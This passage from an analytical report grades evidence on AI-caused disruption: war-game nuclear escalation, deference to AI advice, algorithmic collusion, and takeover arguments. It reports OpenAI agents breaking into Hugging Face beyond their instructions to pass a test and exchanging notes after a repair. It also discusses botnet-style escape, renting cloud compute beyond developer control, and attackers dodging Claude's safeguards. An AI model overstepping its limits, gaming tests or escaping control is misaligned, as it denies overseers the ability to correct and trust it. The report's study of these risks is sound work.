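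The score did not fall significantly over the course of the games for any model in any scenario. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario that began without a conflict. The paper reports this as a 256% increase, but it is a 156% increase, because the final score was 2.56 times the first. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20 per game.

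These scores depend on how the researchers set up the game. A country that makes one peaceful gesture and one non-violent escalation scores 10 overall, so a mixed policy counts as escalation. Some countries were also instructed to change the world order, which gave them reasons for conflict even in the neutral scenario. The counts of nuclear actions don't depend on the scoring weights, so they are better evidence, but they came mostly from models that are now obsolete.

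#### Comparison with human experts

Whether such choices are bad depends partly on what people would do in the same position. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models that simulated teams. The players advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

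For 16 of the game's 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less than the oldest did. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But after a de-escalatory first move, the models turned aggressive in the second in 73% to 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the experts, though the margins of error are wide.

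The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones. Their members rarely disagreed, and their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath. A government that used such a simulation to predict how a particular group of leaders would react could be badly misled.

#### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models and got a more alarming result. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when losing. Full nuclear war broke out three times, but only once because a model chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser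 nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75% with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain these changes. Even so, a safety test without time pressure would have made the model seem misleadingly cautious.

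The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded something would normally lose territory, so the absence of concessions is partly a sensible response to the scoring. Real leaders would not automatically gain territory by using nuclear weapons.

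Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the scoring and the opponent. They asked eight models to recommend one of several listed actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

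Payne's 95% is higher partly because Payne counted games instead of decisions. The games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of the games would include at least one case. The rest of the gap must have other causes, and the rules of the game are an obvious candidate.

The models' inconsistency may matter more than their aggression to a government seeking advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The study has no human answers for comparison, and experts might also disagree, but an official who asked only once would not know that the model could easily have given different advice.

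Small changes to the instructions can have even larger effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in which its side was already winning. The rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, but was 37% when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Touchent deliberately made the set-up amoral: a launch always won, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Four of the models recommended launching in almost every run, whatever the language.

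No player in these studies had anything at stake. Human experts in a war game don't either, but they know what a war would mean for them. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. If a model refused in real use, that would be safer than any response recorded in the game. Escalation by AI in war games is therefore "shown in tests", while the claim that AI advice would worsen a real crisis is still "argued".

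### Deference to AI advice

Automation bias can take two forms, according to Bengio and colleagues. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they act on the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers have to give people some wrong advice to measure the second form, because following correct advice is not an error.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

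The trial measures the effect of wrong advice, not whether doctors would do better without AI, because both groups had it. The errors were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, which the benefits of a useful system could outweigh.

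#### Trials in which AI helped

Trials with unaltered AI advice give a better idea of the net effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the second, from 2025, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In the third, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

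Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone in any of the three. One explanation is that the doctors sometimes rejected correct advice. Too little trust also causes bad decisions, and an agency that warned its staff against automation bias could make this problem worse.

Explanations from an AI system do not reliably improve decisions. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

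#### Effort and time pressure

The size of the bias depends on the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI tool made for that purpose. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of a critical threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7% understates the risk that a wrong suggestion will mislead an expert, because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right.

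Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they already thought well of AI. Many offices create these conditions, for example by letting a benefits officer approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written paragraph to reject it. The officer then has a reason to approve the recommendation that is unrelated to the case.

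#### Persuasion

People may also follow AI because it argues well. AISI and the University of Oxford compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was reliably more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could earn a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

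The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The result may also be limited because canvassers usually talk to people in person, not in writing. Donating to charity is not a bad decision, and the participants were not officials acting for an institution. Still, the study shows that a person in the loop may be a weak safeguard if the AI can argue at length.

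### Many decisions failing together

The best-known example of automated decisions failing together is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered, all within about half an hour. According to the official inquiry by the two US market regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, which tracked the share prices of large US companies. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

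High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. By then the disruption had reached individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US prosecutors charged a trader in London who had placed fake orders that day, though how much he contributed to the disruption is disputed.

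None of these programs was a general AI system, and each broadly followed its instructions. The crash came from their reactions to one another, as in the cascades in power grids. The crash is good evidence that automated decisions can fail together within minutes, and that a short pause can stop such a failure.

#### Collusion among learning algorithms

Algorithms can also settle on the same harmful behaviour without a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know something about an asset's true value. If such a trader buys heavily, the price rises and reveals what she knows. The informed traders would earn most as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could take a larger share of the profit by trading more.

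The researchers replaced the informed traders with algorithms that learned by trial and error. In slides that share the paper's title, Yang (2025) describes these as separate Q-learning algorithms playing the same trading game repeatedly. Q-learning is a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. The algorithms earned higher profits than competition would allow, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

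Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In markets with little random trading, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously until a price movement suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, and then to retaliate by doing the same. In other conditions, they all traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Each gave up aggressive trading too soon after losing money on it through bad luck.

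Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. This is a fair objection to the wording, and it matters legally because competition authorities usually look for an agreement. The simulated market was less efficient whether or not the behavior counts as collusion. But inefficient prices cost investors money without interrupting a service, so the study is only indirect evidence about disruption.

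#### Language models as traders and depositors

Experiments with language models give mixed results. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how far above that level prices rose.

Herding, in which people copy others' trades and ignore their own information, is more relevant to a crash. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people. The models herded less than people because they relied more on their own information. They could be induced to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the best way to do so. On this evidence, AI advice could make some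 bubbles less likely.

The models in these experiments had different private information, which is a favourable condition. The experiments therefore do not test the danger in the earlier small-bank example, where all the customers got the same advice and nobody had to copy anyone.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates bank runs using language models in place of human depositors, who influence one another through social networks. Its scenarios include Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, two US banks that failed in 2023, and it checks the models' choices against laboratory experiments with people. Because the models stand in for people, the simulation is better suited to studying how panic spreads among human depositors than to studying what would happen if people let AI make their savings decisions. Correlated failure of decisions by general AI is "shown in tests" at most,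 and the test results are mixed.

### General AI in government and the armed forces

Evidence from real institutions consists mostly of single cases. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. In letters to a Senate committee chairman that October, they explained that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other had used Perplexity, and that both drafts had gone out without the usual review. This is an observed case of general AI introducing errors into official decisions because people did not check its output. The harm was brief because the judges replaced the rulings, but they did so only after lawyers in the cases noticed the errors.

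ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the US government's cost-cutting team had used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract and listed more than a thousand as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department canceled some of the contracts on the list, but it is unclear how many it would have kept without the AI.

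AI use in ordinary casework seems more cautious. Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises interviews with asylum seekers, and published its evaluation in 2025. An official still decided each claim. The tool saved officials 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial. Someone caught these errors by looking for them, but an official who used the tool every day to save time would have less reason to read the whole transcript.

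#### Military use

Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for planning in a simulated conflict. In early 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US command for the Middle East was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, including during strikes on Iran. This is evidence that the model was used in real operations, but it does not establish how often officers followed its suggestions or whether a wrong suggestion led to a wrong strike.

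Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The medical trials show why such a promise is incomplete. A commander who must decide within minutes may formally be in control but still depend on a summary or list of options that AI prepared.

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest case of automated decisions failing on a national scale, though it did not involve general AI. The government ran it between 2015 and 2019 to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to disprove the debt or repay it.

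Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Under the rule, she would be assigned A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and judged to have been overpaid.

The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began, and welfare recipients and tribunals objected for years while it ran.

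The calculation could be done on paper, so causing this harm did not require a more capable AI system, which might even have noticed the mistake. The scheme failed on such a scale because it applied one rule to everyone, removed most of the human checks, and made people with little money prove the computer wrong. A government could recreate all these conditions with general AI, and the errors would be harder to find because a language model's mistakes do not follow a formula that a court can examine.

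#### Grades for the three problems

Bad decisions involving general AI and deference to it both deserve the grade "observed", but only at the scale of individual rulings and contracts. More dangerous versions, such as escalation in a nuclear crisis, have appeared only in experiments. In Robodebt and the flash crash, many decisions failed together in real institutions, but the software was older and simpler. For general AI, failure on that scale is still graded "argued". The argument is fairly strong for government casework, where the same institutions could repeat a known mistake with a new tool. It is weaker for financial markets, because regulators have added automatic pauses since 2010 and experiments with language models have produced conflicting results.

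## Arguments that disruption could become catastrophic

Most of the outages described so far ended within a day, and the services came back much as before. Three arguments describe how AI could do damage that lasts far longer or cannot be reversed. In the first, AI agents seize computers across the internet. In the second, institutions keep running but gradually stop serving people. In the third, many small disruptions leave society too weak to survive a shock. Each argument as a whole is graded "argued" because it concerns conditions that do not yet exist, but some of their steps have better support.

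### A botnet across the internet

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. One of his reasons was the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* reports his worry that such a swarm could be 6 to 12 months away. He wrote that it might be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls through malicious software without the owners' permission.

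Amodei wrote about what a swarm could do, not what one will do. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, he may still have been right about the capability. He also gave few details of how a takeover would happen, as Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out. The warning depends on at least four steps:

1. Agents get into computers at a very large number of organisations. Grade: observed for single companies, argued for anything close to the whole internet.
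2. They survive attempts to remove them, for example by copying themselves to other machines. Grade: shown in tests for some of the separate skills, argued for survival on real networks.
3. They act against the wishes of the people who run them. Grade: observed, at Hugging Face and in AISI's tests of July 2026.
4. The damage lasts longer than ordinary repairs would take. Grade: argued.

This argument differs from a warning Amodei gave in January mainly in its third step. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared a future AI system, running as millions of copies, to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. He wrote that it would have a good chance of taking over the world if for some reason it chose to. By September he could cite real agents that had gone beyond their instructions. However, they did so to pass a test, which is very different from trying to keep control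 of the world's computers.

There is also a little evidence on the second step. After OpenAI repaired its server and restarted the tests, its agents found new ways to exchange notes within about a day. But they could do this only because OpenAI was still running them, whereas a botnet would have to keep running after its developer tried to switch it off.

#### Scale and cost

Security experts disagree about whether a takeover is feasible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that one would be nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that a swarm could have a global impact by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Both could be right. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed less than 1% of Windows machines but caused trouble around the world, so a swarm could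 do enormous damage without taking over the whole internet. This more modest claim is much easier to defend than Amodei's.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the problem of cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap because it runs on its victims' devices, while a swarm of AI agents also needs models and a lot of computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, the provider can notice and cut them off. If they use an open one, someone has to pay for the computers. Break-ins in the Cairn campaign cost about $50 each, and at that rate a million would cost $50 million.

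That figure could fall sharply if the agents found a flaw in widely used software, because the same method would then work on many machines. According to Sabin, the security company Calif used AI to help build a worm, a self-spreading program that could take over people's WeChat accounts and pass to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A worm written with AI's help may not need a model to spread.

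Agents might also avoid paying. In one of the campaigns that Amazon described, agents stole keys to commercial models, although the providers could still have cancelled them. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, suggests another way in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). An agent could contact a cloud company and arrange to run on the company's computers, beyond its developer's control. Aguirre was not describing an actual incident.

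#### Amodei's expertise and interests

Amodei heads a leading laboratory, so he can see unreleased models and the details of incidents that outsiders learn about late or never. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He also has a commercial interest, because a warning that AI could soon seize the internet makes his company's products seem powerful, and a slower pace could help the leading companies stay ahead. Quartz wrote that his January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

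But slowing down would also cost Anthropic money, and *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company committed to the first part of Amodei's three-part plan without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit independent evaluators. In the reply quoted by Tom's Guide, he does not endorse the botnet forecast.

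Amodei based the period of 6 to 12 months on the accelerating progress of AI. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 6 over his period. But nobody knows how long a task it would be to take over the internet and keep control of it, so the trend cannot confirm his timeline.

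### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without any attack. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content even when it does not care about them. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has earned about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI replaces most of this labour, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

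The argument makes six claims:

1. The economy, culture and governments mostly produce what people want, though not automatically. Grade: observed, as a matter of history in which AI played no part.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. Grade: disputed, because the dependence is real but nobody has established how much it explains.
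3. If they come to depend on people less, people will lose influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want. Grade: argued.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively. Grade: shown in tests, but only narrowly, by language models that set prices above the competitive level.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse, as when companies use their profits to influence the law. Grade: observed for companies that people run, such as tobacco firms, and argued for AI.
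6. If all the systems drift together, people may be unable to influence what happens to them or even to meet their basic needs. Grade: argued.

Taxes illustrate the third claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting €1 billion from schools eventually costs a government €1.5 billion in tax revenue, because less educated people earn less. Even a government indifferent to children would then lose €500 million by making the cut. If AI does most of the work in the economy and the lost tax is only €200 million, the same cut saves the government €800 million.

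Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was already one when it found the oil. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government has less need of its citizens' taxes. It is less clear that they could survive if the government also had less need of citizens as soldiers, judges and civil servants, whom oil money does not replace.

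Another reason for doubt is that democracies pay for retired people's pensions and health care without needing their work, largely because retired people vote. But these countries still depend on younger workers, so they do not show what voting would achieve if a government needed nobody's labour.

#### Why people might not stop it

Competition could make it hard for companies and governments to resist handing decisions to AI systems, even if none of those systems seeks power. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind its rivals.

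Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed the profits of AI and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would depend on the government for money, instead of the government depending on them. They might be richer than today and still have little say, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

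Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that would worsen the loss of influence but leaves out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or their say in decisions tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Countries also differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers, so Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that the loss of influence would be global.

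*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a state with advanced AI could detect unrest and suppress it early. The English machine-breakers are weak evidence against this, because Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived effects. The point about countries is more convincing, because the loss would be worldwide only if competition were strong enough to defeat every government that chose differently, and it has seldom been that strong.

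Even on Jedlička's own view, serious disruption could occur before AI is capable of the feared harm. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and expectations about AI could have similar effects. After the outages of November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that someone he knew in technology suspected superintelligence. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he was also 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. One of the outages had hit the country's largest bank, where such a rumour could do real harm.

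The evidence from public institutions is mixed. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand, and governments responded to a quarter of them with AI tools for staff, a small step towards offices that need fewer people. But where AI contributed to the surges, it did so by making it easier for people to demand things from the state. At least in the short term, AI can increase citizens' influence over an institution as well as reduce it.

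### Many small disruptions

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. The usual accounts are "decisive", meaning that a single abrupt event does the damage, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the best-known example, people tell a system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes all the world's resources to do so, including those people need to live. The botnet is similar in that one swarm does the harm, but damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would fall far short of extinction.

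In the "accumulative" alternative, no single AI system is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. It has four steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause separate, limited disruptions. Grade: observed, for example when agents deleted companies' data.
2. The disruptions spread through connected parts of society and make one another worse. Grade: argued.
3. Society becomes less able to recover. Grade: argued.
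4. A shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. Grade: argued.

Disruptions could become catastrophic if they arrive faster than people can recover from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 units of reserves, such as spare staff, money and public trust. Each month, disruptions use up ten units and the country rebuilds eight. After three years it has 28 left, so a shock that uses up 30 would exhaust its reserves, though the country could have absorbed that shock at the start. If it could rebuild ten units a month, its reserves would not shrink. Similarly, a court's backlog grows when cases arrive faster than the court can decide them.

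Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and convincing AI-made falsehoods have destroyed people's trust in what they read. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, rumours hinder the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

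The story is a thought experiment, and it does not illustrate the hypothesis very well. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To support the claim that small disruptions are what matters, the story would need a trigger that societies now survive, such as a bad storm or a recession.

Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but poor evidence that one can cause permanent collapse, because most of what it disrupted recovered.

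The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is a fair argument for collecting data, but she does not specify how much damage would be too much. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, and almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm it.

Jedlička's objection about missing feedback also applies here, though Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Disruptions often prompt people to make systems safer, as when US regulators added automatic trading pauses after the flash crash of 2010. But the response can be too slow. Virginia's data centres disconnected from the grid in 2024 and again, on a larger scale, in 2026, before any enforceable national rule required them to stay connected. The third step would hold if responses were too slow in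 many sectors at once.

### Multiplying the steps

A common way to dismiss such scenarios is to multiply. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

This is correct only if the steps are independent, so that one of them happening does not change the chances of the others. In arguments about AI, one very capable system could make several steps likely at once. Suppose there is an even chance that such a system will exist. If it does, each step has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of each step is still 50%, but the chance of all five is now

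0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Dependence between the steps can also make a catastrophe less likely. If the first step alarmed defenders so much that the chance of each later step fell to 20%, the total would be 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or 0.08%. Forecasters should therefore estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. For the botnet, they would estimate how well agents would survive after a large intrusion had put every security team on alert.

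The number of steps is partly a matter of choice. A sceptic who splits each of the five steps into two, and again gives each a 50% chance, gets a combined probability of about 0.1% without any new evidence. A believer can make the opposite mistake by hiding several doubtful steps inside one vague phrase such as "taking over the internet". Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained to Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they would come about.

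Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps works best for the botnet argument, because all four of its steps have to happen. In the accumulative argument, catastrophe requires enough disruptions but no particular one, so multiplying their probabilities would badly understate the risk. It still requires society to lose its ability to recover and then suffer a shock it cannot absorb.

### AI as a normal technology

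Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that people will adopt AI gradually and keep control of it, as they have with other technologies. They say organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

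They also expect unsafe products to fail commercially. They note that, of four self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse records and did not last. In slides for a talk on the same argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk it covers. By this it means that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty, which shows that a speculative risk can still deserve research.

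Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, and they accept that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They propose preventing this by avoiding such concentration.

Slow adoption is a good answer to the two gradual arguments, which require organisations to hand over a lot of work. It gives people time to notice the effects and change course. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's argument, because nobody at Hugging Face had decided to adopt OpenAI's agents. The agents broke in during a test, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI identified the behaviour before releasing the main model involved, but only after the break-in had affected another company.

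*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the essay's predictions, on forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters give this some support, at least for written persuasion. But a mistaken prediction about persuasion is weak evidence about how quickly an electricity company will let AI run its control room. The reply also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

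#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in email filters, secure software and well-protected infrastructure, rather than rely on models to behave well. A request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud, and the model has no information to distinguish the two. The external defences would help against attacks by either people or AI agents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for more diffuse risks, which could include the slow loss of human influence.

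Someone has to build these defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay that also favours resilience, acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. The PHP2Shell emergency was harder to contain because most PHP installations were running outdated versions. Resilience is a sensible policy, but until governments and companies pay for it, it gives little reason to think the danger is small. Narayanan's slides conclude more optimistically that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track".

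AI can also help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. It had first tried leading commercial models, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that their safety restrictions blocked the analysis of malicious software, so the company switched to another model, GLM. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such restrictions could deprive defenders of tools while determined attackers found others. Attackers do seem to find them, since Anthropic told Sabin that some had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

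#### Repair when the fault fights back

The November 2026 outages are some evidence that people can contain and repair large failures. Aircraft already in the air landed safely during the ground stop, and Microsoft restored email in about a day. Engineers can also disconnect a damaged system and rebuild it from a clean copy.

However, in those cases the fault stayed the same while engineers worked on it. Agents that survived attempts to remove them could cause new damage after each repair, and recovery would last until defenders had found every copy or cut off its computing power. Defenders have some experience of this with human intruders, who often leave themselves a way back in, but none with thousands of agents at once.

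Manual fallbacks also depend on people who know how to use them. If a power company dismisses the staff who can run a plant by hand, a later attack will do more damage. Gradually replacing people with AI could therefore make a sudden catastrophe more plausible, even if no institution ever stops serving people altogether.

### What would change the grades

Contrary evidence can lower the grade of a step in an argument or make the whole argument less convincing, but it cannot lower the whole argument's grade, which is already "argued", the lowest grade.

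| Argument | Evidence that would raise a grade | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | In a realistic test, agents copy themselves across a defended network and survive removal. This would move the second step to "shown in tests". If it happened on real networks without human direction, the step would be "observed". | New models stop taking unauthorised actions in repeated, realistic tests. For those models, the third step would fall to "argued". |
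| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that replace most of their staff with AI become less responsive than similar ones that don't. This would move the third claim to "observed" for those institutions. | Governments that need little human labour serve people just as well for many years. The second claim would then lose most of its support. |
| Accumulation | AI-caused failures in one sector repeatedly set off failures in others, or recovery takes longer each time. This would move the second or third step to "observed". | Recovery from comparable shocks gets faster while AI use grows, which would count heavily against the third step. |

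A test or an incident could provide evidence about the botnet within a week, while evaluating the other two arguments requires measurements over many years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

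## Expert surveys and forecasts

Experts' estimates of how likely AI is to cause an unprecedented disaster depend heavily on the size of the disaster. On one panel in 2026, the median expert thought it more likely than not that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI advanced slowly and 5% if it advanced quickly. Because these forecasts are beliefs, they cannot raise a risk above the grade "argued", but they help show which dangers experts take seriously and how far they disagree.

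### Odds of a major accident or attack

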